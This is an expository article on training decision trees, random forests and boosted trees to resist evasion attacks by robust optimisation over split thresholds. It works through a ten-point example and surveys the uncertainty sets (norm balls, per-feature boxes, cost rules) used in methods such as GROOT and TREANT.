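# Training decision trees and tree ensembles against adversarial inputs: robust optimisation over split thresholds

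## Decision trees, evasion attacks and robust optimisation

A decision tree is a machine-learning model that makes a prediction by comparing the features of an input, one at a time, with fixed numbers called thresholds. Each comparison sends the input down a left or right branch, and the leaf it reaches gives the prediction. A tree that screens card payments might compare the amount with 900 euros and then, for larger payments, compare the age of the account with 30 days. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, describe trees and combinations of trees as prominent choices for tabular data in sensitive fields such as health care and finance. These models have a simple structure and take little compute to train.

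An attacker can exploit the same thresholds to get a wrong prediction. A fraudster who learns that the tree treats payments above 900 euros differently can charge 895. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial input, and to withstand such inputs, a tree needs thresholds chosen with the attacker in mind. Robust optimisation formalises this by fixing the set of changes an attacker may make, finding the most damaging change for each candidate model, and choosing the model that performs best under its own most damaging change.

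### How an algorithm grows a tree

Training starts with a set of points at a single node, the root. Each point has numerical features and a known class. The algorithm scores every possible split of the points, makes the best one, and repeats the process on each of the two resulting groups, which become new nodes. The following ten points, with two features and two classes, illustrate the procedure.

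| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0 |
| E | 0.48 | 0.2 | 0 |
| F | 0.52 | 0.8 | 1 |
| G | 0.55 | 0.8 | 1 |
| H | 0.70 | 0.2 | 1 |
| I | 0.80 | 0.8 | 1 |
| J | 0.90 | 0.8 | 1 |

For each feature, the algorithm needs to try only one threshold between each pair of neighbouring values, since every threshold in the same gap divides the points the same way. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, use the midpoint of the gap. Points with values below the threshold η go left, and the rest go right. Feature 1 has ten distinct values, so it has nine candidate thresholds, from 0.15 to 0.85. Feature 2 has two values and one candidate, 0.50.

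To compare the candidates the algorithm needs a score, and the most common one rests on Gini impurity. For a node with N₀ points of class 0 and N₁ points of class 1, Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, write it as

G(N₀, N₁) = 1 − (N₀ / (N₀ + N₁))² − (N₁ / (N₀ + N₁))²

This is the chance that two random draws from the node, with replacement, give different classes. It is 0 for a node with a single class and 0.5 for an even mixture. The score of a split is the average impurity of its two sides, with each side weighted by its number of points. If L₀ and L₁ are the class counts on the left and R₀ and R₁ those on the right, then

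S = [(L₀ + L₁) · G(L₀, L₁) + (R₀ + R₁) · G(R₀, R₁)] / (L₀ + L₁ + R₀ + R₁)

and the algorithm looks for the split with the lowest S.

Unlike with Gini impurity, a higher information gain is better. Information gain is the entropy of the parent node minus the weighted average entropy of the two sides. The entropy of a node is H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of class 1. The choice between the two criteria seldom matters. Vos and Verwer cite an earlier comparison in which the criteria behaved differently in only 2% of cases, and they prefer Gini impurity because it needs no logarithm.

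Splitting feature 1 at η = 0.465 sends four points of class 0 left, so the left side has an impurity of 0. The right side has one point of class 0 and five of class 1, so its impurity is 1 − 1/36 − 25/36, or about 0.278. The weighted score is 0.6 × 0.278 ≈ 0.167. The next table gives the other candidates, except the thresholds of feature 1 above 0.50, which mirror those below and have the same scores.

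| Split | Left (class 0, class 1) | Right (class 0, class 1) | Weighted Gini | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at 0.15 | 1, 0 | 4, 5 | 0.444 | 0.108 |
| Feature 1 at 0.25 | 2, 0 | 3, 5 | 0.375 | 0.236 |
| Feature 1 at 0.375 | 3, 0 | 2, 5 | 0.286 | 0.396 |
| Feature 1 at 0.465 | 4, 0 | 1, 5 | 0.167 | 0.610 |
| Feature 1 at 0.50 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 2 at 0.50 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 0.320 | 0.278 |

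Both criteria select the split on feature 1 at 0.50. Each side then holds a single class, so the tree is complete. It predicts class 0 if feature 1 is below 0.50 and class 1 otherwise, which classifies all ten points correctly. A tree with one split and two leaves is called a stump. This one is also what Chen and colleagues call a natural tree, meaning a tree trained without accounting for an attacker.

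Real data rarely separate so cleanly, so the algorithm keeps splitting until each node is pure, too small to divide, or at the maximum depth the user allows. Each leaf predicts the majority class among its training points, or reports the class shares as probabilities. The algorithm is greedy, meaning it takes the best split at each node without checking how that split affects later ones. *Decision Trees*, a chapter in the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, explains that greedy algorithms are used because finding the best possible tree is NP-complete under several definitions of "best". In practice, this means that no known method is fast on every data set.

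### Forests and boosted trees

A single decision tree is often not very accurate, so most applications combine many. A random forest, introduced in *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001), predicts the class that most of its trees vote for. Each tree is trained on a random sample drawn with replacement from the original training set, which leaves out about a third of the points. At every node, the algorithm considers only a small random subset of the features, and it grows each tree to full size. This randomness makes the trees err on different inputs, so the majority vote is right more often than a typical tree. On a letter-recognition task with 15,000 training points, Breiman estimated an error of 19.8% for the individual trees and measured 3.5% for the forest.

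Gradient boosting adds trees together instead. The output for an input x is a sum, f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x), where each f is a tree with a number in each leaf. The algorithm builds the trees one at a time, without changing earlier ones. Before each new tree, it computes the slope g and curvature h of the loss at every training point, given the current sum. These define a local approximation of the loss, and the algorithm chooses the splits and leaf values that reduce it the most. Suppose the ten points all start from a sum of 0, which under logistic loss means a probability of 0.5 for class 1. Each class-1 point then has g = −0.5 and h = 0.25. A leaf that holds all five of them receives the value 2.5 / 1.25 = 2 (if the algorithm puts no penalty on large values), which raises their probability to 0.88. The algorithm then builds the second tree to reduce the remaining loss. The best-known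 software for gradient boosting is XGBoost. Chen and colleagues report that it was used in 17 of the 29 winning solutions published in 2015 on the blog of Kaggle, a competition site.

### Evasion attacks, and why thresholds invite them

In an evasion attack, the attacker takes an input that a trained model would classify correctly and changes it so that the model gets it wrong. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes this from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the model by interfering with training, for instance by inserting or modifying training points. Under evasion the training data are clean and the thresholds stay fixed. Robust training still moves training points around in its calculations, because they stand in for future inputs, which an attacker will be able to change. Vos and Verwer assume that the attacker knows everything about the model, including every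 threshold. This assumption is pessimistic, but a defence that holds under it also holds against attackers who know less.

A decision tree's predictions are constant within each region and jump at its edge; the scikit-learn documentation describes them as "neither smooth nor continuous". A small change in the input can therefore change the predicted class. If point E moves from 0.48 to 0.50 on feature 1, the prediction changes from class 0 to class 1. Such jumps are not unique to trees, since every classifier has a boundary where its output changes. A tree's vulnerability depends on how many inputs lie close to that boundary, which ordinary tree training does not control.

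This is because the formula for S contains only the four class counts. Suppose D and E had the feature-1 values 0.32 and 0.35, and F and G had 0.65 and 0.68. The best threshold would still be 0.50 and its impurity would still be 0, even though the gap around it would be 0.30 wide instead of 0.04. The midpoint rule helps a little by centring the threshold in its gap, but the algorithm applies it only after using the score to choose a gap.

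Suppose an attacker can change each feature of a point by at most the perturbation size ε = 0.1. Changing feature 2 has no effect on the natural stump, which doesn't use it. On feature 1, the attacker can push D and E up to 0.50 or beyond, and F and G below 0.50, so the stump misclassifies all four. The attacker can raise C only to 0.40 and lower H only to 0.60, and the other points are further from the threshold, so the stump still classifies six of the ten points correctly.

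Gerlach and colleagues call this kind of measure adversarial accuracy and define it as the share of points whose prediction stays the same under every allowed change. Taken literally, this definition would give a perfect score to a model that returns the same class for every input, so the count should include only points the model also classifies correctly. Counted this way, the natural stump has an ordinary accuracy of 1 and an adversarial accuracy of 0.6. The adversarial accuracy depends heavily on ε, rising to 0.8 at ε = 0.03, where only E and F can cross, and falling to 0.4 at ε = 0.25, where C and H can cross as well.

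Models trained on real data show the same weakness, at least in some fields. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) computed the smallest change needed to fool different models on a handwritten-digit task. Boosted trees and random forests were consistently more brittle than linear models, neural networks and a support vector machine, despite competitive accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary boosted model of 200 trees on MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. It classified 98% of the test images correctly, but their attack fooled it with changes that, at the most altered pixel in each image, averaged 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1.

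Many attacks on neural networks follow the gradient of the loss, and these fail against a tree because its flat regions offer no useful gradient. An attacker can still read the thresholds off the model, or try random changes and watch the output. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers, even gives XGBoost's constant leaves as the reason for its high susceptibility to random search.

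Some tree ensembles are less fragile. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained a random forest and an XGBoost model to detect malicious network traffic and let the attacker alter only 42 of the 82 features, roughly those that a sender can influence. With a budget that lets a typical feature roughly double, an exact search proved that no allowed change could hide at least 99.8% of the tested attacks from the forest or, after rounding, 100.0% from XGBoost. Zaro had not expected the trees to be so robust. He tentatively suggests, but did not test, that many splits use features the attacker cannot change, such as the server's replies. If he is right, a nearby threshold is dangerous only when the attacker can move the feature it applies to, so claims about the robustness of trees need to specify what the attacker can do.

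### The worst case as a training objective

Ordinary learning picks the model f that has the smallest average loss L on the training points as they are:

minimise over f: (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of n training points and yᵢ its class. Robust optimisation replaces each point by an uncertainty set U(xᵢ), which contains all the inputs into which the attacker can turn xᵢ, and charges the model for the worst of them:

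minimise over f: (1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ in U(xᵢ) of L(f(x′), yᵢ)

In the ten-point example, U(xᵢ) is a square with sides of 0.2 centred on the point, though other attackers require other shapes. The order of the two operations means that the learner chooses a model first and the attacker then chooses x′ with full knowledge of it. If the loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, the robust objective is 1 minus the adversarial accuracy, so the natural stump has an objective of 0.4.

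Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect with a sketch of a different small data set, in which a horizontal and a vertical line compete to be the split. In terms of error rates, their numbers are:

| Split | Error on unchanged points | Error after the worst changes |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Vertical | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Ordinary learning minimises the first column and chooses the horizontal line, while robust optimisation minimises the second and chooses the vertical line, which makes one more error in ten when nobody attacks. With ε = 0, each uncertainty set contains only the original point, so the two columns are identical and the two methods are the same.

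Researchers had already trained neural networks in this min-max form, using gradients to search for the worst x′, but trees need a different method. At a single split, only the side of η on which x′ falls matters, so the attacker chooses left or right for each point close enough to η to cross it. These points vary with η, so each candidate threshold has its own worst case. A learner therefore cannot compute the worst changes once, apply them to the training set and then grow a tree in the usual way.

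## The changes an attacker may make to an input

The uncertainty set U(x) holds every input that the attacker can turn x into. It always includes x, since the attacker can leave the input alone. The attacker's changes do not alter the class, so a payment with a stolen card remains fraudulent when the thief charges 895 euros instead of 905.

A training set needs an uncertainty set as well. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, a paper about a tree-learning algorithm of the same name, define it as all the data sets that result from replacing each point with some member of its own uncertainty set. This is the product

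U(D) = U(x₁) × U(x₂) × … × U(xₙ)

which means that each point moves independently of the others. If the model's predictions are already fixed, the most damaging data set is the one in which every point sits at its own worst place, so the attacker's problem breaks up into n small ones.

The natural stump's adversarial accuracy of 0.6 at ε = 0.1 depends on this independence, since all four movable points cross at once. If the attacker could alter only one of the ten points, the accuracy would be 0.9, and the points would no longer be independent, because moving E would rule out moving F. The product is a sensible default when the inputs come from different people, since one fraudster's payment rarely limits what another can do.

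### Boxes

The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single feature. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε can therefore reach

U(x) = {x′ : |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every feature j}

This set, called the ℓ∞ ball, is a box of half-width ε around x. It has one interval per feature, and the attacker can pick any value in each. For point E, at (0.48, 0.2), the intervals are 0.38 to 0.58 and 0.1 to 0.3.

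A single ε makes sense only when all the features share a scale, and even then it can allow changes that are hard to make. Suppose payments go up to 10,000 euros and account ages up to 3,650 days, and both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Then ε = 0.1 lets the attacker change the payment by 1,000 euros, which is easy for a fraudster, and the age of the account by a year, which is not.

Direction matters too. As Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, a malware author can easily add unneeded libraries to a program but cannot easily remove the ones it uses. With signatures it is the other way round: removing one is easy, while adding one from Microsoft is hard. A more general box therefore has a separate limit for each feature and direction:

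U(x) = [x₁ − l₁, x₁ + h₁] × … × [x_d − l_d, x_d + h_d]

GROOT, the tree-growing algorithm of Vos and Verwer, takes such a pair of limits for every numerical feature. These pairs cover several kinds of feature:

| What the attacker can do to the feature | Limit down (l) | Limit up (h) |
|---|---|---|
| Move it by up to ε either way | ε | ε |
| Only increase it | 0 | ∞ |
| Only decrease it | ∞ | 0 |
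| Set it to anything | ∞ | ∞ |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

In Zaro's study of network traffic, for example, 40 of the 82 features belong in the last row.

The altered input must also be valid. A payment cannot be negative, so its interval has to stop at zero. Clipping the interval makes no difference to a tree, because the thresholds lie between values in the training data and therefore inside the valid range. Restricting a feature to whole numbers can make a difference. If a tree splits the number of cards a customer holds at 3.5, and ε is 0.7, the interval for a customer with three cards extends to 3.7. The box then allows the input to cross the threshold, even though the interval contains no whole number above 3.5. A box also contains impossible inputs if it treats linked features separately, such as a customer's total spending and average payment, because changing one usually changes the other.

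Boxes suit trees because a split compares only one feature with its threshold. The attacker can send x left if xⱼ − lⱼ < η and right if xⱼ + hⱼ ≥ η, and can choose the side if both conditions hold. Moving one feature across a threshold does not reduce how far the attacker can move the others at later splits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, give this independence as the reason the ℓ∞ norm is easier to handle than other norms, and why most earlier work on trees used it.

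### Budgets shared between features

Other norms limit the total change. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the features, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs. The ℓ0 norm counts how many features change, regardless of how far each one moves. Under all three, changing one feature leaves less of the limit for the others.

A tree predicts class 1 only if both features are at least 0.50. A point at (0.42, 0.42) lies 0.08 below each threshold, and the attacker has to cross both to change the prediction.

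| Attacker's limit | Needed to cross one threshold | Needed to cross both | Can cross both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes |
| ℓ2, 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.113 | No |
| ℓ1, 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | No |
| ℓ0, one feature | 1 | 2 | No |

All four attackers can cross either threshold. A learner that examined each split separately would conclude that the point can reach the class-1 leaf, which is true only of the ℓ∞ attacker. To avoid this mistake, Wang and colleagues keep track of the budget along each path. If E is the set of splits at which the point had to cross a threshold, the budget that remains is

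ε(x) = (εᵖ − Σ |xⱼ − η|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where the sum runs over the splits in E, and j and η are the feature and threshold of each. After the first crossing, the ℓ1 attacker has 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.02 left. The ℓ2 attacker has √(0.01 − 0.0064) = 0.06, which is also too little for a second crossing. Wang and colleagues use each feature only once on a path. Otherwise, two crossings on the same feature could charge the attacker twice for the same movement.

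The choice between ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ has no effect on a stump, because a stump uses only one feature and the attacker can change it by up to ε under any of the three norms. The natural stump therefore has an adversarial accuracy of 0.6 under all three when ε = 0.1. The norms differ when an attack must change several features, and the difference grows with the number of features. Changing 100 features by ε each is within an ℓ∞ limit of ε, but it requires a limit of 10ε under ℓ2 and 100ε under ℓ1.

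For the same ε, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls fit inside the box, so a model that withstands every change in the box also withstands every change in those balls. But training against the box may sacrifice accuracy to prevent attacks that a budget would rule out.

Shared budgets also make trained models harder to check. If every two boxes in a collection overlap, all of them share a point, so an algorithm can test them in pairs. This rule can fail when one of the sets is an ℓ1 ball. In the example above, the ball overlaps the region where feature 1 is at least 0.50 and the region where feature 2 is at least 0.50, and those regions overlap each other, but no input in the ball lies in both. Wang and colleagues prove that exact verification of a sum of stumps is NP-complete for ℓ1, ℓ2 and every other norm strictly between ℓ0 and ℓ∞. Fast algorithms exist for ℓ0 and ℓ∞.

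The ℓ0 norm describes an attacker who can change one or two fields to any value. In the ten-point example, such an attacker can get every point misclassified by changing feature 1, which reduces the natural stump's adversarial accuracy to 0. Wang and colleagues tested ensembles of 20 stumps trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. When an attacker could alter any one feature, the error reached 95.62% on a breast-cancer data set and 100% on a diabetes data set, but only 4.50% on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 5, presumably because a single pixel has little effect on the classification. Conversely, according to Chen, Wang and colleagues, Kantchelian and colleagues found that hardening a model against ℓ0 attacks made it weaker against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. The uncertainty set used in training therefore has to resemble the attacks the model will face.

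### Rules, costs and partial attacks

TREANT describes the attacker with rules instead of a norm. Each rule applies to one feature and has a precondition, a range of changes and a cost. If the feature lies in the interval [a, b], the attacker may add any amount between δₗ and δᵤ to it and pays k. The attacker can apply the rules in any order and as often as desired until the budget K runs out, and U(x) contains everything reachable in this way. (The loss that TREANT minimises against this attacker is a separate matter.)

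Calzavara and colleagues wrote six such rules for a census data set:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Claim to work without pay, for someone who never worked | 1 |
| Claim never to have married, for someone divorced or separated | 1 |
| Give the occupation as "other service" | 1 |
| Lower the education level by one | 20 |
| Add up to $2,000 of capital gains | 50 |
| Add up to 4 working hours a week | 100 |

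With a budget of 30, an attacker can make the applicable changes that use little of it and lower the education level once. With 60, the attacker can add the capital gains or lower the education level, but not both. The available changes also depend on the input's original values, because the rules have preconditions. In the rules for a credit data set, a customer can use 10 units of the budget to raise their credit limit by 20,000 New Taiwan dollars, but only if the limit is below 200,000. A customer with a limit of 170,000 can therefore raise it, while one with a limit of 250,000 cannot.

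Rules can imitate a box, but they may need a limit on how often each rule is applied. To compare TREANT with GROOT on an ℓ∞ box of half-width 0.1, Vos and Verwer gave TREANT rules that move a feature by up to 0.1 at a cost of 1, and a budget equal to the depth of the tree. With trees of depth 4, an attacker could then apply the same rule four times and move one feature by 0.4. Vos and Verwer therefore modified TREANT to use each rule only once per feature; preliminary tests without this change had given poor results.

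Chen, Wang and colleagues keep the box and use security knowledge to set its sides. An expert rates the cost of increasing and of decreasing each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. Each rating corresponds to a percentage of the feature's maximum value, with smaller percentages for higher costs. The rating takes several factors into account:

- The money the change requires. A new domain name is cheaper than a new server.
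- The damage to the attack itself. A website that secretly mines cryptocurrency cannot easily do without the function that does the mining.
- The suspicion the change would arouse. An account that sends more tweets than 99% of users is easier to notice.
- The direction of the change, and whether the attacker starts from a harmless or a malicious example.

On a data set of spam links on Twitter, the best of 19 cost-aware models made evasion 10.6 times as costly as an ordinarily trained model did, according to a measure based on the same kind of cost ratings. Wider boxes generally reduced accuracy and produced more false alarms, but did not always make the model more robust.

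Chen, Wang and colleagues also claim that their constraints are as expressive as TREANT's rules. This is plausible for limits on individual features, but a box cannot represent a budget that several features share, and they leave total budgets to future work. In another of their examples, the limits depend on the model's output. If the model scores a malicious point above 0.9, the attacker can only increase a given feature. For other malicious points, the attacker can change that feature by 10% in either direction. The allowed values still form an interval for a given model, but that interval can change whenever training changes the scores.

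A budget can also depend on what the attacker stands to gain. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) considers an attacker who attacks only if the gain minus the cost of the changes is at least a margin τ. If the changes do not affect the gain g(x), each point has its own budget of g(x) − τ. With τ = 0, a fraudster can spend ten times as much on disguising a $2,000 payment as on disguising a $200 one. In the paper's experiments, defences that gave every point the same budget could make a model less robust against these profit-seeking attackers, while defences designed for profit-seeking attackers worked well against both them and attackers with the same budget for every point.

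The first of Vos and Verwer's two further refinements lets only malicious points move, since an honest sender has no reason to make an email look like spam. The uncertainty set of each benign point then contains only that point. If class 1 is malicious in the ten-point example, only F and G can cross the natural stump's threshold, and the stump's adversarial accuracy is 0.8 instead of 0.6.

The second refinement is a parameter ρ, the fraction of points that attackers will try to move. Many malware authors, for instance, will not rewrite their code to evade a particular detector. At each candidate threshold, GROOT lets only a fraction ρ of the movable points cross and keeps the rest on their original side. With ρ = 0.5, two of the natural stump's four movable points would cross, giving an accuracy of 0.8. Vos and Verwer set ρ to 1 in the experiments in their 2020 preprint, so those experiments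 don't show how smaller values perform.

A product of boxes requires both the points and the features of each point to move independently. The attackers described so far compare as follows:

| Attacker | Independent points | Independent features |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball, or a box with separate limits | Yes | Yes |
| Cost-aware box | Yes | Yes |
| Only the malicious class moves | Yes | Yes |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ0 budget | Yes | No |
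| TREANT's rules with a shared budget | Yes | No |
| Profit-seeking attacker whose costs add up | Yes | No |
| Exactly a fraction ρ of the points attack | No | Yes |

The last row depends on how one interprets ρ. If ρ caps the number of attackers, whether one point can be an attacker depends on how many others are. If each point is an attacker with probability ρ, the expected loss of a finished model is (1 − ρ) times its ordinary loss plus ρ times its robust loss, and both are averages over separate points. GROOT's procedure matches neither interpretation exactly. It randomly selects a new set of non-attacking points at every node, so the same point can count as an attacker at one split but not at the next.

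### Choosing the perturbation size

Even a simple box needs a value for ε, and Gerlach and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, earlier researchers chose it arbitrarily for each data set. They propose to measure how vulnerable an ordinary model is and to derive ε from that. Their measure is the attacker's success rate,

s(ε) = 1 − (adversarial accuracy at ε) / (ordinary accuracy)

The quantity s is the share of correct predictions that the attacker can flip. The value of ε is chosen to make s about 10%. This target is low because detection systems are likely to catch larger changes.

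The procedure first trains a plain random forest on 80% of the data, because robust training would already require a value for ε. Using an initial guess for ε, an exact solver checks which of the remaining points an attacker could get misclassified. The procedure then computes s, adjusts ε by a standard root-finding method and repeats the check. It stops when s is within two percentage points of the target or when ε has practically stopped changing. It stores the smallest successful change found for each point so that it need not solve every case again.

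A small example can use the natural stump in place of the forest. At ε = 0.02, points E and F can both reach 0.50, but only E crosses, because a point at 0.50 falls on the right, so s is exactly 10%. With any larger ε, F also crosses and s jumps to 20%. By this standard, the ε of 0.1 in the ten-point example is very large, since it gives a success rate of 40%.

Gerlach and colleagues applied the procedure to six data sets. They then trained new plain forests, tuned for both ordinary and adversarial accuracy, and tested them at the chosen ε. The last column of the table is calculated from the forests' median accuracies.

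| Data set | Chosen ε | Accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 11% |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 10% |
| German credit | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 4% |
| Adult (census) | 0.0033 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1% |
| Microsoft malware | 0.007 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 29% |
| IEEE fraud detection | 0.000152 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 87% |

The chosen values differ by a factor of about 400, which is a good reason not to use the same ε everywhere. However, the success rate is close to 10% for only two of the six data sets. Gerlach and colleagues suggest that tuning the new forests partly for robustness could explain the rates below 10%, but it could not explain the 29% and 87%. One possible explanation is that many points in the fraud data lie at nearly the same distance from a threshold, so a slightly different forest exposes all of them at once. The 10% rate applies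 to the forest used in the search and does not carry over reliably to another forest trained on the same data.

On the larger or more complex data sets, deeper trees led to a smaller ε, while the number of trees mattered little once there were enough of them. Gerlach and colleagues therefore suggest searching with fewer trees of the intended depth. Using a tenth of the trees made the search 10 to over 1,000 times faster.

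The data limit how large ε can sensibly be. If an attacker can move two points of different classes to the same place, no model can classify both correctly under attack, because it makes only one prediction there. Vos and Verwer, in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees against Adversarial Examples*, use this to derive an upper bound on any model's adversarial accuracy. They pair up as many conflicting points as possible, using each point at most once, and any model must misclassify at least one point in each pair under attack.

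With ℓ∞ boxes, two points of different classes conflict if they differ by at most 2ε on every feature. In the ten-point example with ε = 0.1, no points conflict, so the bound is 1. The natural stump's score of 0.6 is therefore due to the stump, not the data. At ε = 0.12, C conflicts with F and E with H, which lowers the bound to 0.8. At ε = 0.3, all ten points can be grouped into conflicting pairs, and the bound is 0.5. A model that always predicts the same class achieves that, so training against such a large ε would be pointless.

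### How realistic these sets are

Norm balls come mainly from research on images, where a small distance is meant to guarantee that people will not notice the change. Kireev and colleagues object that imperceptibility has no clear meaning for tabular data. It is hard to say whether raising a payment from $200 to $201, or replacing an Android phone with an iPhone, is imperceptible. Imperceptibility may not matter either, since a fraudster would make a very noticeable change from $200 to $2,000 if it evaded the detector. They want the limit to reflect what a change costs the attacker. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) makes a similar case for financial limits and adds that inaccurate assumptions about attackers have left research on tabular data without well-motivated benchmarks.

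A badly chosen set of allowed changes can make a model look safer than it is. Chen, Wang and colleagues illustrate this with four points and a split trained against an ℓ∞ box. The split appears to classify 75% of the points correctly under attack, but its accuracy is only 50% against the realistic attacker, who can move one feature further than the box allows and the other less far. A split trained against the realistic limits classifies all four points correctly, with or without an attack.

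Categorical features are particularly difficult to handle. Gerlach and colleagues replace the categories with numbers, which they acknowledge distorts the distances between categories. If a feature has four categories coded 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, an attacker with ε = 0.1 cannot change the category. If it has eleven evenly spaced categories, the same attacker can switch to the next one on the list, even though the order may mean nothing.

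Part of this objection applies only to the use of one symmetric ε for all features. Separate limits for each feature and direction allow for fixed features, one-way changes and differences in how hard features are to change. Categorical features can also keep the product structure if a list of the categories the attacker can reach replaces the interval. A point can then go either way at a split if its list contains categories on both sides. This takes more computing time, because GROOT searches every way of dividing the categories into two groups, and the number of ways doubles with each additional category.

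The set of allowed changes does not have to be exact. Kireev and colleagues note that every approach, including their own, depends on knowledge of the field, but that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs. A model that is robust against an attacker with those costs is also robust against any attacker whose costs are higher. Similarly, a guarantee for a box covers a real attacker if the box contains every change that attacker can make.

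This reply is convincing when the box closely fits the possible attacks, but less so when the features share a budget. Suppose an attacker can falsify any one of 20 fields. The smallest box that contains all these attacks also contains an attack that falsifies all 20 fields at once, which hardly any useful model could withstand. In such cases, modelling the budget is worth the extra computation.

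More detailed descriptions of the attacker are not necessarily more accurate, though. Calzavara and colleagues chose the features for their rules based on each feature's importance and distribution in the data, not on a study of actual fraud. Vos and Verwer concede that a user-chosen norm can be an unrealistic assumption, and that the public data sets in their GROOT experiments were not made for research on attacks. The guarantees in this field therefore depend on an accurate estimate of what attackers can change, and few of the experiments test that estimate.

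## The training points that can cross a threshold

Given the uncertainty sets, a learner can work out which training points an attacker could push across each threshold. Let x be a point's value on the feature that a split uses, and let l and h be the attacker's limits for lowering and raising it. The attacker can choose the point's side if x − l < η and x + h ≥ η, which is the same as

η − h ≤ x < η + l

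Chen and colleagues call the points at a node that meet this condition the ambiguity set. All other points stay on the same side of the threshold whatever the attacker does. A certain-left point has x < η − h, so even the largest increase leaves it below the threshold. A certain-right point has x ≥ η + l, so even the largest decrease leaves it at or above the threshold.

The contents of the set depend heavily on what the attacker can do to the feature:

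| What the attacker can do to the feature | Ambiguity set at η |
|---|---|
| Move it by up to ε either way | Points with η − ε ≤ x < η + ε |
| Only increase it, by any amount | All points below η |
| Only decrease it, by any amount | All points at or above η |
| Set it to anything | All points |
| Nothing | No points |

If only malicious points can move, the benign ones drop out of the set.

The upward limit h appears at the lower end of the range because points below the threshold have to rise to cross it. The pseudocode in Vos and Verwer's preprint on GROOT seems to swap the two limits. The swap has no effect when the limits are equal, but a literal implementation would treat a feature that can only increase as one that can only decrease.

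In the ten-point example, with ε = 0.1, three splits divide the points as follows:

| Split | Certain left | Ambiguity set | Certain right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at 0.50 | A, B, C | D, E, F, G | H, I, J |
| Feature 1 at 0.59 | A, B, C, D, E | F, G | H, I, J |
| Feature 2 at 0.50 | A, B, D, E, H | None | C, F, G, I, J |

The natural stump uses the first of these splits, and its ambiguity set contains the four points that the attacker can make it misclassify. On feature 2, every point lies 0.3 from the threshold, so none can cross it.

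### Points at the edge of the range

When l = h = ε, the condition becomes η − ε ≤ x < η + ε. Chen and colleagues also include points with x = η + ε, although their trees send only values strictly below η to the left. At η = 0.60, an adversary can move point H from 0.70 down to 0.60 but no further, and an input at 0.60 goes right. H is therefore a certain-right point, but it is ambiguous under their definition. A learner using that definition would calculate an adversarial accuracy of 0.7 for a stump at 0.60, when the true value is 0.8.

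This mistake is on the safe side because it can only overestimate the attacker. Leaving out the lower end would be worse. At η = 0.58, the attacker can raise point E from 0.48 to exactly 0.58, which sends it to the right branch, but a learner that required x to be strictly above η − ε would treat E as safe.

The tree's rule for ties determines which endpoint belongs in the set. GROOT sends inputs with x = η to the left, so its ambiguity set contains the points with η − ε < x ≤ η + ε, and H can cross at 0.60. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, use the exact range when they check a finished sum of stumps, but include both endpoints when they train trees.

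Exact ties are rare if the values have many decimals, but common if the features are whole numbers or the learner tries thresholds at x − ε and x + ε. Andriushchenko and Hein avoid ties by shifting each such threshold outwards by a tiny amount ν. Vos and Verwer face a related problem in their later work on optimal trees because their solver does not accept strict inequalities, so they add a small constant to one side of the condition.

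### Margins and other kinds of ambiguity

A point's geometric margin is its distance from the nearest place where the model's prediction changes. For a stump with different predictions in its two leaves, this is the distance from x to η, so when l = h = ε, the ambiguity set consists of the points with a margin of at most ε, apart from ties. In a larger tree, the set can also include points with larger margins, because a point may cross a threshold and still land in a leaf with the same prediction. The ambiguity set does not depend on the points' classes. At η = 0.625, it contains G, which is misclassified, and H, which is correctly classified, but not F, which is also misclassified.

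Boosting research also uses a functional margin, y · F(x), where F(x) is the model's output and y is the class, coded as −1 or 1. It measures how strongly the output favours the correct class. As Andriushchenko and Hein point out, earlier work on "robust" boosting aimed at large functional margins or at resistance to outliers, rather than at resistance to an attacker. Suppose the first boosted tree for the ten points splits feature 1 at 0.50 and has leaf values of −2 and 2. Every point then has a functional margin of 2, even though A is 0.40 away from the threshold and E is only 0.02 away.

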